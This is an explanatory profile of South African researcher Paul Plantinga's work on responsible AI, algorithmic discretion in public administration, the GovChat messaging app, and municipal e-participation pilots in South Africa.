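# Paul Plantinga on responsible AI and digital government in African public sectors

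## Who is Paul Plantinga, and what does he work on?

Paul Plantinga is a researcher at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public research agency for the social sciences and humanities. He studies how African governments adopt digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He writes mainly about the judgement officials exercise once software handles part of a decision, about online consultation between municipalities and residents, and about the laws and institutions that could govern AI. He trained as an electrical engineer and worked in telecommunications before researching government. He wrote most of his work on AI policy with co-authors, some of them in Namibia and Botswana.

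Over about a decade, African countries passed laws on personal data and cybercrime, and several then began to write national AI strategies and appoint AI advisory bodies, as Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues describe in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024). The same governments often struggle to build the capacity to regulate new industries, and they depend heavily on donors and consultants. In much of his writing, Plantinga worries about whether ministries can carry out the policies they have announced.

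### What the terms mean

Digital government is the use of digital technology in public administration, both inside offices (a payroll database, for example) and in services to the public, such as a website where people apply for a grant. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, scores governments on it with two indices. The 2026 round covers 36 members and eight candidates for membership, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, and even in these countries many public institutions struggle to keep pace with what citizens and businesses expect. No OECD member is African, so these scores are of limited help with the countries Plantinga writes about.

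He pays at least as much attention to the systems used inside government offices as to government websites. In *Digital discretion and public administration in Africa*, Plantinga (2022) describes a shift in responsibility for decisions from officials who deal with the public to the officials, consultants and companies who design the software.

E-participation is the use of digital tools to let residents influence planning, budgets and policy, and oversee how officials carry them out. Commenting on a draft municipal budget through an app is both digital government and e-participation, while paying a water bill online is only digital government because it gives the resident no say in decisions. Plantinga discussed why e-participation is difficult to do well on a civic technology podcast, which the HSRC publicised in *Doing online participation right* (2024). He drew on his work with municipalities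 and stressed tools that start from what users need.

Responsible AI is the loosest of these terms. Plantinga and colleagues use it to mean the ethical development, deployment and use of AI systems that put fairness, accountability, transparency and benefit to society first. They call it a "widely used heuristic", which seems right, because the term combines principles that the OECD, the European Union and the engineering body IEEE had each published, and it is not by itself enough for a ministry to decide what to buy or forbid. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds a good deal of African research under this name, wants AI that is "safe, inclusive, rights-based, ethical and sustainable". IDRC's list leaves out accountability and transparency but includes sustainability, which is not on the researchers' list. Hardly anyone would object to an item on either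 list, but disagreements start when a government has to rank the items or define one precisely.

AI guidelines usually treat autonomy as an individual's freedom to make rational choices. Plantinga and colleagues cite Mhlambi and Tiribelli, who argue that in many African contexts a person is autonomous only through relations with other people. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights could provide a legal basis for AI rules that reflect this view because, unusually for a treaty, it protects collective rights as well as individual ones. But Plantinga and his colleagues also complain, fairly, that people invoke African values more often than they explain what those values would require, or how to balance a group's rights against an individual's.

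They use "AI" more broadly than people do in everyday talk. Following UNESCO and the OECD, they include software that applies rules people have written as well as software that learns patterns from data. For rule-based software, a regulator would look at how people configured the rules and whether the system operates as expected. For software that learns, the regulator would look at the training data, how new data change the model, and how accurate and fair its predictions are. Under this definition, a program that checks grant applications against fixed criteria could count as AI, and governments ran such programs long before anyone wrote a national AI strategy. That makes it much easier to see AI as a continuation of earlier government computing, as Plantinga tends to do.

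### From telecoms to the HSRC

Plantinga received a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg in 2000 and a master's in 2004, according to his author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. He also worked as a "solution architect and engineer", someone who designs how the parts of a large technical system fit together. That work was in mobile telecoms and VoIP (voice calls over the internet), according to Civic Tech Africa's *Dr Paul Plantinga*.

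Plantinga received his doctorate in 2012 from the Centre for Organisational and Social Informatics at Monash University in Australia. His doctoral research was on ICT governance, which is how organisations and states direct and control their information and communication technology.

Before joining the HSRC, he ran open data and open innovation work from 2012 to 2016 at The Innovation Hub, an agency of the provincial government of Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg and Pretoria. Open data is data that a government publishes for anyone to reuse, and open innovation means looking for ideas and solutions outside one's own organisation.

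South Africa set up the HSRC in 1968 as its statutory research agency. In *Social science that makes a difference*, the HSRC describes itself as Africa's largest dedicated institute for the social sciences and humanities. According to its summary, an Act of 2008 now requires it to research development problems in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa, and to inform the making and monitoring of policy. Plantinga therefore writes about the state while working for a state body, and that body's legal duty to inform policy probably helps explain why his papers so often end with advice to officials.

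At the HSRC, Plantinga managed the Policy Action Network, which brings researchers and policymakers together. According to HSRC's *Science in Society*, a unit in the council's Impact Centre now does the network's work and also produces policy briefs and syntheses of existing evidence. ICEGOV's *Paul Plantinga*, a biography from a conference series on electronic governance, also lists an EU-funded project to expand digital participation in South African local planning.

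Plantinga's current title is probably Chief Research Specialist, which appears directly under his name in *Who We Are*, the HSRC's staff directory. The Conversation lists him as a research specialist, and the HSRC called him a senior research manager in May 2024. His biography in the directory still uses the older managerial title, but it matches his conference biographies almost word for word, so it is most likely old text that nobody has updated.

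### Rachel Adams and the African Observatory on Responsible AI

The ICEGOV biography also lists "establishing" the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which does research and policy work, among Plantinga's projects. This does not necessarily mean that he founded or ran it. Three institutions have been involved in the observatory, and Rachel Adams, a researcher on AI, transparency and inequality, links all three.

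In December 2020 IDRC and Sweden's development agency launched Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D), a four-year programme worth 20 million Canadian dollars. They chose African partners through open calls and gave them grants of between 300,000 and 1.2 million dollars. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, published about a year later, reports that the observatory went to Research ICT Africa, with Adams as project leader. Research ICT Africa is an independent think tank, about two decades old, that studies digital policy and regulation, especially who gains and loses from digitalisation. It has no formal tie to the HSRC's statutory role.

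AI4D's *African Observatory on Responsible AI* lists three research themes from the observatory's first plan: the effects of AI on race, gender and ethnicity; its effects on democracy, especially elections; and legislation to hold governments and companies to account for their use of AI. The observatory's starting date is uncertain. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, gives 2022, but in May 2024 Adams's current organisation referred to three years of work, which suggests 2021. Both dates could be right if the grant came some months before the public launch.

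The HSRC was also involved in the observatory. Its entry titled *African Observatory on responsible AI*, which also names the IDRC, lists Adams as project leader. A second HSRC entry, *Our Research*, lists Carolina Roscigno and Plantinga as leaders. Neither entry is dated. The simplest reading is that Adams led the work while she was at the HSRC, then moved to Research ICT Africa and led it from there, leaving the HSRC's part to Roscigno and Plantinga. This is consistent with other records of her career. HSRC Press published a book on human rights and new technology in 2021 with Adams as lead author, and a later profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge lists her as principal researcher at Research ICT Africa. This sequence is a reconstruction, but the entries do support that Plantinga shared the lead of the HSRC's project, which is a smaller role than founding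 the observatory.

Adams moved again in 2024, launching the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in Cape Town, in May. The Center's *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024) named the observatory as one of two projects it would house, along with the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' policies and practice. The observatory received a "major grant" in July, according to the Center. Adams now leads the observatory's second phase with Fola Adeleke, according to AI4D's *Rachel Adams*, although AI4D's project entry still lists Research ICT Africa as the responsible organisation.

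In 2026 the observatory is one of the Global Center's two flagship projects, and its funders are IDRC and the British foreign ministry. It runs university short courses, keeps a map of AI uses across Africa and works with policymakers. The HSRC remains a partner. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes questions on AI that the Global Center added to the HSRC's national survey of social attitudes. Based on 3,095 interviews, around two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to. This makes it harder to involve the public in AI policy, since people who barely know the term are unlikely to attend a consultation about it. The HSRC also takes part in a network of African and Asian policymakers for which the Global Center acts as secretariat. These institutional ties do not show what Plantinga himself now does with the observatory.

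Plantinga and Adams wrote a 2022 UNESCO study of AI policy in Southern Africa with eight others. Adams was probably already at Research ICT Africa by then. Kristophina Shilongo and Oarabile Mudongo also worked on the study, and both later wrote the 2024 policy-learning paper with Plantinga. Adams was not a co-author of that paper, but it cites her.

She is connected to the 2024 paper through its funding. IDRC's grant to Research ICT Africa for the observatory supported the research, but none of the six authors lists Research ICT Africa as an affiliation. Plantinga and Michael Gastrow were at the HSRC; the others listed Mozilla, Consumers International, the civic technology group OpenUp or no institution. Plantinga and colleagues declare that the funder had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The paper's content gives some reason to believe them. The observatory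 set out to promote AI policies and "enabling legislation", while Plantinga and colleagues want governments to look hard at their existing laws before writing new ones. The two aims are compatible, but a funder trying to influence the conclusion would probably have chosen one that supported the observatory's aims more directly.

### Main texts

- 2022: *Digital discretion and public administration in Africa*, by Plantinga alone, a literature review on software and officials' decisions; journal version in *Information Development*, 2024.
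- 2022: *Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa*, a UNESCO research report with Shilongo, Adams and seven others.
- 2024: *Implementing e-Participation in Africa*, with Nonkululeko Dlamini and Tanja Gordon, on the roles public officials can play.
- 2024: *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, by Plantinga and colleagues, on existing policy and law in twelve countries; published in *Data & Policy*.

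## What happens to officials' judgement when African governments adopt AI?

Officials usually have some freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case, which specialists in public administration call discretion. A social worker uses it when she accepts a grandmother's sworn statement in place of a lost birth certificate. In *Digital discretion and public administration in Africa*, Plantinga asks who has this discretion once a government installs software. He posted the paper in January 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it mostly concerns systems that recommend decisions to officials.

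### From the clerk to the software designer

Street-level bureaucrats, such as clerks in a grants office, deal directly with the public and decide individual cases. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that information technology was moving discretion away from these officials. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), their core insight was that individual civil servants cede room for judgement to IT systems.

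Plantinga starts from the same shift and calls the people who design the software and its rules "system-level bureaucrats". The shift does not necessarily reduce the total amount of discretion, because an analyst who settles a question once for every applicant in the country has more power than any clerk had.

Designing software then becomes a way of making policy. If a law says that an applicant must be "in need", somebody has to turn those words into fields, cut-off points and error messages. Some legislators now try to do part of this work themselves. *The Double Darkness of Digitalization* describes "digital-ready legislation", which uses simple rules and unambiguous terms so that software can process more cases with less human judgement. A legislature debates such a law, but hardly anyone outside the project sees a threshold that a contractor sets in the software.

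In Plantinga's view, AI also worsens two older problems. One is epistemic dependence, in which officials rely on knowledge they cannot check themselves. The other is policy alienation, in which officials feel estranged from the policy they apply.

The dependence can extend to the people who build the system. *Digital skills won't save us if the problems stem from infrastructures* describes an interview study of a job-matching service in which even some developers struggled to explain at a basic level how the recommendation algorithms worked. This complicates the idea that discretion simply moves to the designers. Whoever chose a fixed rule can defend it, but the designers of a system that learns from data choose the data and the goal, and may be no better than the clerk at explaining why one applicant got a high score.

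### One grant application, decided in two ways

In an invented example, a mother applies for a grant open to people who earn under 5,000 rand a month. Her latest payslip shows 5,400 rand because she worked extra shifts before Christmas. The clerk looks at two earlier payslips, decides that her usual income is below the limit, approves the grant and notes the reason in the file. If the clerk is wrong, a supervisor can read the note and see why.

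Suppose the office buys software that gives every application a risk score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.7. The mother's application scores 0.74, and the clerk cannot see what raised the score. The clerk still formally makes the decision, but there is a queue, and approving a flagged application means writing a justification for a supervisor, while refusing it takes one click.

The choice of 0.7 matters. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 200 of them do not qualify. With the threshold at 0.7, the software flags 150 of those 200, along with 650 people who do qualify. At 0.6, it flags 180 of the 200, along with 1,320 people who qualify. Lowering the threshold catches 30 more ineligible applicants but also flags 670 more eligible ones. Whether that is worth it is a political question about fairness and public money, but in this office a contractor decided it while setting up the software.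 The clerk may not know there was a choice, yet still has to explain to the mother a refusal that the clerk would not have made alone.

### Why African administrations are exposed

Plantinga considers African public administrations "especially vulnerable" when they adopt AI. He cites work that suggests why, including Arthur Goldsmith on foreign aid and statehood in Africa, Richard Heeks and colleagues on digital platforms in countries with institutional gaps, and Ryan Brunette and colleagues on procurement in South Africa's "contract state". When donors pay for a system and consultants build it, discretion may move outside the public service altogether. The people who could explain the design may also leave when the contract ends.

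A lack of skills adds to the problem. Municipal officials often struggle to understand and explain their existing data processing, even without AI, according to the HSRC's GISWatch country report, *AI technologies for responsive local government in South Africa*. The HSRC's repository credits the report to Plantinga, Adams and Parker (2019). It gives only first initials, but "R. Adams" is almost certainly Rachel Adams, who later led the African Observatory on Responsible AI.

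Plantinga has since written more hopefully about what the state can do. In *What capacities and legitimacy can the state use* (2026), a chapter on South Africa's digital economy, he examines four policy areas, including data and algorithms, and finds that some less visible public-sector actors could contribute significant expertise alongside the traditional ones. But South Africa has a larger and better-funded state than most of its neighbours, so this is weak reassurance for the rest of the continent.

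### Four things to weigh before relying on AI

From earlier digital projects in Africa, Plantinga draws four considerations for governments that want to use AI.

**Integrity of recommendations.** Officials need to know whether they can trust a system's recommendations, and in Plantinga's view this depends on local office practices and reliable infrastructure. The 2019 report mentions South African experiments that used machine learning to decide where to place clinics. Even with sound mathematics, such a tool could recommend the wrong place if staff at one site record every visit while staff at another record visits only when the network is working.

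**Inclusive decision-making.** Governments have to balance the "(assumed) objectivity" of algorithms against the influence of different groups. Plantinga's "(assumed)" rightly warns that algorithms may not be objective. The 2019 report gives the example of Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, which expected in its 2018 complaints policy to use AI to consolidate repeat queries. Merging forty reports of one burst pipe saves staff time, but those reports may also come from forty households trying to show the council how angry they are. A street where few people can afford mobile data may send no reports.

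The **exception and accountability** consideration covers how governments fund, develop and use digital platforms. By "exception" Plantinga probably means projects that run outside the ordinary rules. South Africa's social grants show the danger. The social security agency, Sassa, had an unlawful contract with a private company, Cash Paymaster Services. In an opinion piece for Daily Maverick, the non-profit Open Secrets recalled the harm the contract did. Plantinga, Adams and Parker noted in 2019 that unauthorised use of grant recipients' data had also damaged what trust people had in government IT.

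**Complete understanding of people and events.** Governments hope to combine data that departments hold separately. In the grant example, seeing a year of the mother's earnings on the screen would have made the clerk's job easier. Plantinga treats this as an aspiration that carries risks. One risk, described in the 2019 report, is that people are easier to identify from supposedly anonymous records in areas with small populations. In a village, only one resident may match a given combination of race, gender and education. Combining data also gives more power to whoever runs the database, which speeds up the shift that worries Plantinga.

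### What the HSRC researchers made of GovChat

The 2019 report is mainly about GovChat, an app that let South Africans message their municipal councillors. The Department of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs (CoGTA), the national ministry responsible for municipalities, launched it with a private company in September 2018. Deputy Minister Andries Nel presented it as a world first for its use of WhatsApp, in a speech the government published as *Launch of GovChat*.

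People could also reach GovChat through a website or USSD, a text-based service that works without a smartphone. They could rate police stations and schools, view service requests, and offer blankets or food for a ward councillor to collect. CoGTA expected the app to make government "instantly accessible" to more than 16 million people.

In 2019, GovChat's plans included AI-generated responses and "predictive trend mapping", and in 2020 they included questions in everyday language. Software that answers, sorts and forecasts complaints affects which problems a councillor notices, so these features would have given their designers some of the councillor's discretion over priorities, though none of them would have made a legal decision about anyone.

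Plantinga, Adams and Parker saw problems with access from the start. They reported internet penetration of 53.7 per cent in South Africa and 83 per cent in Kenya. Prepaid data in South Africa was among the most expensive on the continent, and connections were worst in rural areas, where residents stood to gain most from contacting a councillor remotely. USSD helped, but smartphones allowed much richer communication. Virtual assistants at the time worked mostly in English.

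Trust was a problem too. Residents had reason to wonder what the state would do with their messages, because Johannesburg was upgrading its street cameras for facial recognition. The researchers also described mistrust inside local government, where some people resisted technology that might expose mismanagement.

Plantinga, Adams and Parker were more sceptical about explanation than many advocates of transparency. South Africa's data protection law suggests giving people "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of automated processing, but they doubted that this would always be feasible or useful with complex AI that keeps changing. They wanted government to define a reasonable level of explanation for both AI and the simpler automated systems already in use.

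The researchers' last concern was small datasets. A model trained on a few hundred local records can mistake coincidences in those records for real patterns and then predict new cases badly, which is known as overfitting. The researchers worried that collecting more data, the usual remedy, would lead municipalities to feed national and global systems while their residents lost control of the information. They suggested looking at data cooperatives, in which the people who contribute data keep control of it.

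The algorithmic impact assessment is the most practical of the report's eight recommendations. A public body doing one typically sets out what a system will do, whose data it uses, whom its mistakes could hurt and how those people could get a mistake corrected. Plantinga, Adams and Parker valued the assessment chiefly as a way to start a broad discussion. It could have made someone in the invented grants office write down the 0.7 threshold, and the 650 eligible people it would flag, while there was still time to change the threshold.

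The other recommendations were:

- better public understanding of science and technology, including AI;
- principles for algorithmic accountability that municipalities could adapt;
- a possible oversight role for legislatures and independent regulators, with the capacity to carry it out;
- public engagement and legal safeguards against unnecessary processing of personal data;
- developers who are better at preventing discrimination and re-identification;
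- ways of collecting and sharing data that strengthen the people who contribute it;
- continued research on translation and user interfaces.

This is a long list for a country whose data protection regulator was not yet fully working, and it has no order of priority. The researchers' more general advice may have been more useful to a municipality. They recommended using AI to improve, not replace, the ways of dealing with government that residents already trust, including face-to-face contact.

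### What became of GovChat

Use of GovChat surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it helped people find testing sites and apply for grants. Traffic peaked at over 12 million messages a day, according to its former chief financial officer, Tandi Haslam, who is quoted at length in *Meta ‘Buy or bury’ in the spotlight in SA* by the lawyer Dingley (2026). The article sides with GovChat in its dispute with Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, so the figure calls for some caution.

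That dispute concerned GovChat's dependence on another company's platform, a problem the 2019 report had not listed. According to ITWeb, WhatsApp wanted to remove GovChat and accused it of repeatedly refusing to comply with WhatsApp's terms of service. South Africa's Competition Tribunal blocked the removal but restricted GovChat's operations. In 2022 the Competition Commission, which investigates such cases, found a prima facie case that Meta had abused its dominance. It referred Meta to the tribunal and proposed a fine of 10 per cent of the company's South African turnover, according to Stuff's *Facebook charged with anticompetitive behaviour* (2022). The commission thought WhatsApp's terms for businesses shielded Meta from potential competitors such as GovChat.

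GovChat also had money problems. In November 2022 its main investor, Capital Appreciation, wrote down a loan of 56.3 million rand, according to Cape Argus' *The meaning of the GovChat CEO’s resignation*. Within days the founder, Eldrid Jordaan, resigned as chief executive, and the chief data officer also left. Mzekandaba (2022) reports in *Shock exits as GovChat CEO, chief data officer quit* that CoGTA had extended GovChat's contract by five years barely three months earlier.

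Open Secrets reported that GovChat had won its contract with Sassa without competitive bidding. It also wrote in Daily Maverick that GovChat had pledged shares and intellectual property, including source code, as security for the loan. Open Secrets feared that a default could give the investor control of the data GovChat held, including data on grant recipients.

By June 2023 GovChat was in business rescue, a South African procedure for companies in financial distress, although BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that the investor was still backing it. In December 2025 GovChat told the tribunal that it was a "dormant shell" and that some of its data no longer existed, according to Daily Maverick's *Competition Tribunal tests limits of GovChat evidence in Meta dominance case*. The main hearing against Meta was still to come, and in June 2026 Dingley described the fight as continuing. It is unclear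 whether GovChat ever deployed its predictive features.

The GovChat case extends Plantinga's argument in a way he may not have had in mind. His system-level bureaucrats design software for the state. WhatsApp's business terms helped determine whether residents could reach a councillor through GovChat, even though WhatsApp did not work for the South African government. An investor also had a claim on GovChat's source code. A ministry may sign a five-year contract for a system and still control very little of it.

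### Can less discretion be a good thing?

In his 2022 review, Plantinga infers AI's effects on officials' decisions from earlier digital projects and does not measure them. His argument therefore depends on how well those projects predict the effects of AI. Others take the same approach in *AI and Exclusion in Public Digital Systems* (2024), which looks for lessons about AI in two South African digital projects that provide money to the public.

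More recent work supports his account of where discretion goes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues that it now tends to concentrate among a few system designers and data analysts. Because nobody can hold software to account, responsibility has to stay with people. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, a preprint from November 2025, argues that tools built on statistical regularities can mishandle unusual cases, such as the mother with the Christmas overtime, and obscure who is responsible. The preprint proposes that AI should support human officials without displacing them. But the clerk with the risk score also had the final say, and that did little to help the mother. Human control only helps if the clerk can see the reasons for a score and has time to disagree with it.

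Discretion also harms people, and Plantinga's argument gives that harm too little weight. A clerk who can overlook one payslip for a stranger can do the same for a cousin or for a bribe, and the people who lose out will rarely hear of it. In *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy examine how AI could improve programmes that now rely on human discretion. They think it could make services fairer or more discriminatory "with equal ease", and that the best use depends partly on how complex the task is. Their framework is theoretical, so it does not establish that AI reduces favouritism.

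The case for limiting officials' discretion is strongest where the rule is simple. If a grant depends on age and residence, ordinary software can apply the rule the same way to everyone, and applicants can check the result. An opaque risk score protects much less well against favouritism, because someone with access to its settings could favour a whole group and be harder to catch than a clerk who helps a cousin. Any mistake or bias in the score would also reach every office at once.

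A government could test this before a national rollout by giving the score to some grant offices, chosen at random, and leaving the others as they are. An independent team could then recheck a sample of files from both groups and count both the wrongful refusals and the grants made to ineligible people with ties to staff.

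## What did his work with South African municipalities show?

In his research on e-participation, Plantinga studies officials who have more say over their tools than the clerk in the grants office, who had to use software that somebody else had designed. These officials collect residents' comments on a draft budget, for example, and decide whether to do so online.

### Do bureaucrats get in the way?

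In *Implementing e-Participation in Africa*, Plantinga, Dlamini and Gordon (2024) carried out a desk analysis of existing e-participation projects, most of them African. Many such projects in Africa fail, and people often blame a clash of cultures, either because the technology comes from countries with different values or because officials who are used to procedure cannot work with developers who prize openness and speed. Plantinga and his colleagues argue that little is known about what officials do in these projects, or whether their values conflict with the developers'.

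Plantinga and colleagues conclude that e-participation needs officials with a mix of roles and values. Legal specialists write guidelines that keep a project within data protection law, communications officials learn to moderate conversations on social media, and technology developers look for new ways to verify people's identity online. For example, a municipal lawyer might hold up a launch until there is a written rule on who can see residents' phone numbers. The developer may find her obstructive, but a resident who wants to criticise the mayor may refuse to take part without that rule.

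This is a useful correction to the idea that bureaucratic habits simply obstruct digital projects, but a desk analysis cannot show that projects fail for lack of a lawyer or a moderator. That would require comparing projects that had one with similar projects that did not.

### The ePPMOSA pilots

The HSRC worked directly with such officials through the e-Participation and Policy Modelling Platform for South Africa (ePPMOSA). The national science department set up the platform for 2022 to 2025, with money from the European Union and South Africa's National Treasury. The HSRC led the work, with the University of KwaZulu-Natal and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) as partners, according to HSRC's *e-Participation project*.

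Ayodele, Plantinga and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the early pilots in *How Do Researchers and Public Officials Co-Navigate e-Participation Implementation?* They used participatory action research, in which researchers and the people affected try to change something together and learn from the attempt. The group plans a step, carries it out, observes what happens, reflects on it and plans the next. In ePPMOSA, the researchers worked mostly with officials, and residents had a smaller part.

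Municipalities applied to join, and the science department chose among them. Most likely seven joined and about six pilots started. The paper's abstract mentions pilots in six municipalities, but the body has seven partners, made up of four metros (big-city municipalities) and three smaller municipalities in more rural areas. HSRC's *Empowering participation* (2023) reports a plan for six, five of which had joined by May 2023. Project slides from April 2025, published by the Public Affairs Research Institute (PARI) as *e-Participation in Municipalities and Youth Engagement* (2025), give the number of pilots as "+-6".

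The municipalities already consulted residents through meetings, websites and social media, so the team usually started with those channels. It ran workshops to teach selected residents how to use them, asked afterwards how easy the residents had found them to use, and hoped the residents would teach their neighbours. In one municipality, the team helped run a hackathon where young developers built prototypes of future platforms.

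Much of the work went into making documents readable. A municipality's integrated development plan, which guides its spending for five years, is long, and a resident who cares about one road has to find that road first. The researchers tried extracting the relevant parts by hand and with automated methods. In the April 2025 slides, the team compared ordinary practice with what the pilots were trying:

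| Ordinary practice | What the pilots were trying |
|---|---|
| A website or app | Cheaper tools that work well on a phone |
| Large documents | Priorities and capital spending for each ward |
| Static text | Interactive maps and graphics |
| One-way communication | More open exchange, including tools for use in workshops |
| Documents in English, written comments | More languages and other ways to comment |

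Policy modelling, the other half of the project's name, usually means estimating a policy's effects before anyone adopts it. Ayodele and colleagues say very little about it in their results, and it is unclear what happened to that part of the plan.

### Why the single national platform was dropped

The science department had wanted one platform that many municipalities could use, which would have spread development costs and made results easier to compare. The municipalities were wary because they had few people to maintain an advanced system and worried about the price. Officials also said their communities differed too much for a "one-glove-fits-all" tool. They wanted something simple that ran on a cell phone and used little or no data.

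Some residents also feared that if they commented on a budget on a public platform, their views might leak and somebody might victimise them for it. This gave officials a reason to build on channels that residents already trusted.

The team therefore let each municipality lead. *Design and implementation strategies for e-participation in South Africa*, a policy brief by Dlamini, Plantinga and colleagues (2025), likewise describes adapting the approach to each municipality's social, technical and economic conditions. The collapse of GovChat, the national app for messaging councillors, suggests the officials were right to be cautious.

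But the decision has drawbacks. Seven municipalities that each use different tools will find it harder to share data or meet a common security standard, and the freedom to choose is of little use to a municipality where nobody is able to select a tool. Ayodele and colleagues leave the balance between local adaptation and standardisation for later research.

### Four dynamics in the pilots

Ayodele and colleagues organise their main results around four dynamics: innovation by front-line officials, learning between municipalities, the HSRC's work as an intermediary, and local politics.

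Many of the front-line officials who run public participation wanted to find and use tools themselves. They were not technology specialists, so they started with what was available and became more willing to try harder tools as they gained confidence. The researchers call this bricolage, a French word for making do with whatever is at hand. For example, instead of buying a participation system, an official might collect comments with a free web form, sort them in a spreadsheet and post a summary to a WhatsApp group.

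The researchers see this as a way for front-line officials to regain some of the control that has moved to consultants and software developers, a shift Plantinga described in 2022. It also makes those officials small-scale system designers. If the web form covers only roads and streetlights, a resident can't use it to complain about the clinic.

IT departments may see such tools as "rogue" applications that bring costs and risks. Alienating these departments would be a serious mistake, because a successful tool soon needs their help as more people use it, it has to connect to other municipal systems, and it holds more personal information. The ePPMOSA team encouraged municipalities to include IT, legal, procurement and communications staff in the design sessions. Ayodele and colleagues also warn against romanticising what users can do alone. They are right, because IT departments have good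 reason to worry about a free web form that holds names, phone numbers and complaints about councillors.

Officials were keen to hear from other South African municipalities. The team held three group workshops instead of the planned one, and also arranged exchanges between pairs of municipalities. Officials generally preferred these to trips abroad. Only a few people could have travelled, and the pilot might have suffered if they had not shared what they learned. Colleagues elsewhere in South Africa also faced similar politics and technical problems. The researchers suspect that the greater need is for departments within the same municipality to talk to each other.

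The HSRC team had expected to gather the municipalities' requirements and advise on infrastructure for a platform. Instead, it ended up helping officials identify what their municipalities could already do and introducing them to other officials and civic technology groups. This seems a better use of social scientists than advising on infrastructure, but someone has to continue the work after the project funding ends. Plantinga later wrote that municipalities need continuing support from research institutions, universities and regional bodies. He works for a research institution, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though it may well be true.

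Councillors pass information between the municipality and residents, sometimes through ward WhatsApp groups. A tool that lets residents write directly to the planning office changes who hears a complaint first, and perhaps who gets credit for fixing the problem. Ward committees, which are meant to give residents a voice, are already highly politicised, and digital channels could become politicised too.

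It helped that municipalities had applied to take part. But the application usually came from the municipal manager or the planning office, which still had to win over other departments and the council. Political roles also change often, so an arrangement that suits one set of councillors may not last.

### How much the 2025 paper can establish

The researchers acknowledge that they are describing their own project at an early stage, and they planned to study the views of officials and residents later. They do not measure whether more people or different people took part, or whether any comment changed a plan or budget. They also concede that working mainly with officials risks producing tools that residents do not need.

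The paper is most convincing about why the original plan changed, because the researchers were there when it happened. Its evidence on whether the new approach works better is much weaker, since no municipality tried the national platform for comparison.

Many officials were frustrated that earlier pilots had led nowhere, largely, it seems, because of strict rules on buying technology. Ayodele and colleagues suggest that a pilot can still be worthwhile if the municipality drops the tool, because the official gains knowledge and confidence to use in other projects. That is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise. Researchers who count learning as success should at least check, a year or two later, whether the officials used what they had learned.

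### After the pilots

In August 2025 more than 60 officials from municipalities, Parliament and other bodies met in Cape Town to compare experiences. In HSRC's *Embedding digital participation in municipality planning and policymaking*, Plantinga describes the meeting and the project's pilots, which were built on WhatsApp, simple dashboards and web forms. In one pilot, residents worked in groups on planning and budget data and made joint submissions, which Plantinga thinks can make their proposals more credible. Another aimed to produce a digital tool for community planning workshops.

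Plantinga argues that cheap, available tools ease managers' fears of depending on one supplier. WhatsApp fits this argument poorly, given GovChat's dispute with WhatsApp's owner, Meta. A ward WhatsApp group is probably less exposed than GovChat, whose whole service ran through the platform, but the municipality still does not control the platform's rules.

Plantinga opens the article by claiming that digital participation improves policy responsiveness, but he gives no figures and later writes more cautiously of "potential". He is more specific about the problems. Residents who comment online expect to hear what happened to their comments, so participation staff need answers from the departments that plan and spend. Contracts with outside suppliers and compliance with data protection law also need more care. The HSRC has also helped municipalities update their public participation policies,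 and those policies may outlast any of the tools.

AI appears to have played a small part. Plantinga considers language models critical for handling comments in several languages, but he does not say which pilots used them or how accurate they were. A municipality could check their accuracy by asking staff who speak isiZulu or Sesotho to compare a sample of the original comments with the model's summaries. Otherwise, residents who write in English might get a better hearing than everyone else without anyone noticing.

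The toolkit is easier to find than results. The HSRC started it from its work with the municipalities and a database of more than 300 technologies and projects, and it includes examples from South Africa and abroad. COMPACT, a related project on participation in local government, listed the toolkit among its resources in PARI's *COMPACT Presentation to ePPMOSA E participation Learning Forum August 2025* (2025). COMPACT also planned to release finished tools more widely in 2026. Officials from two of its partner municipalities, uMhlathuze and JB Marks, attended the Cape Town meeting, according to PARI's *e-Participation in Municipalities*. This suggests interest beyond the pilots but does not show how many officials use the toolkit.

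A final evaluation of the pilots does not seem to be public. In *Can e-participation be a transformative innovation in South African policymaking?*, Plantinga, Ayodele and colleagues (2025) prepared a framework for such an evaluation by comparing research on e-participation with research on how small innovations change whole systems. They start from the view that e-participation projects in South Africa tend to stay within single municipal departments, are often short-lived and have little influence on policy.

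### What other researchers have found

Tshishonga, Mthethwa and Rooi describe current practice similarly in *Closing the digital gap through participatory platforms at local government level*, a review of literature on Cape Town and eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. They conclude that residents use participatory platforms mainly to report faults and that nobody has studied the platforms' effectiveness comprehensively. But they also cite work reporting more participation and faster responses in eThekwini. In Cape Town, some platforms already use AI to aggregate comments.

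There is more disagreement about what to fix first. Molobela (2025), in *Implementing e-participation platforms to enhance citizen engagement and participation*, treats digital infrastructure as a central part of the problem, citing internet access of 71 per cent in urban areas and 24 per cent in rural ones. He also recommends that every municipality join ePPMOSA, which was premature because the pilot had yet to show results. Molobela notes that South Africa rose from 61st to 29th on the United Nations e-participation index between 2022 and 2024, but that index rates countries and is a poor guide to e-participation in a rural municipality.

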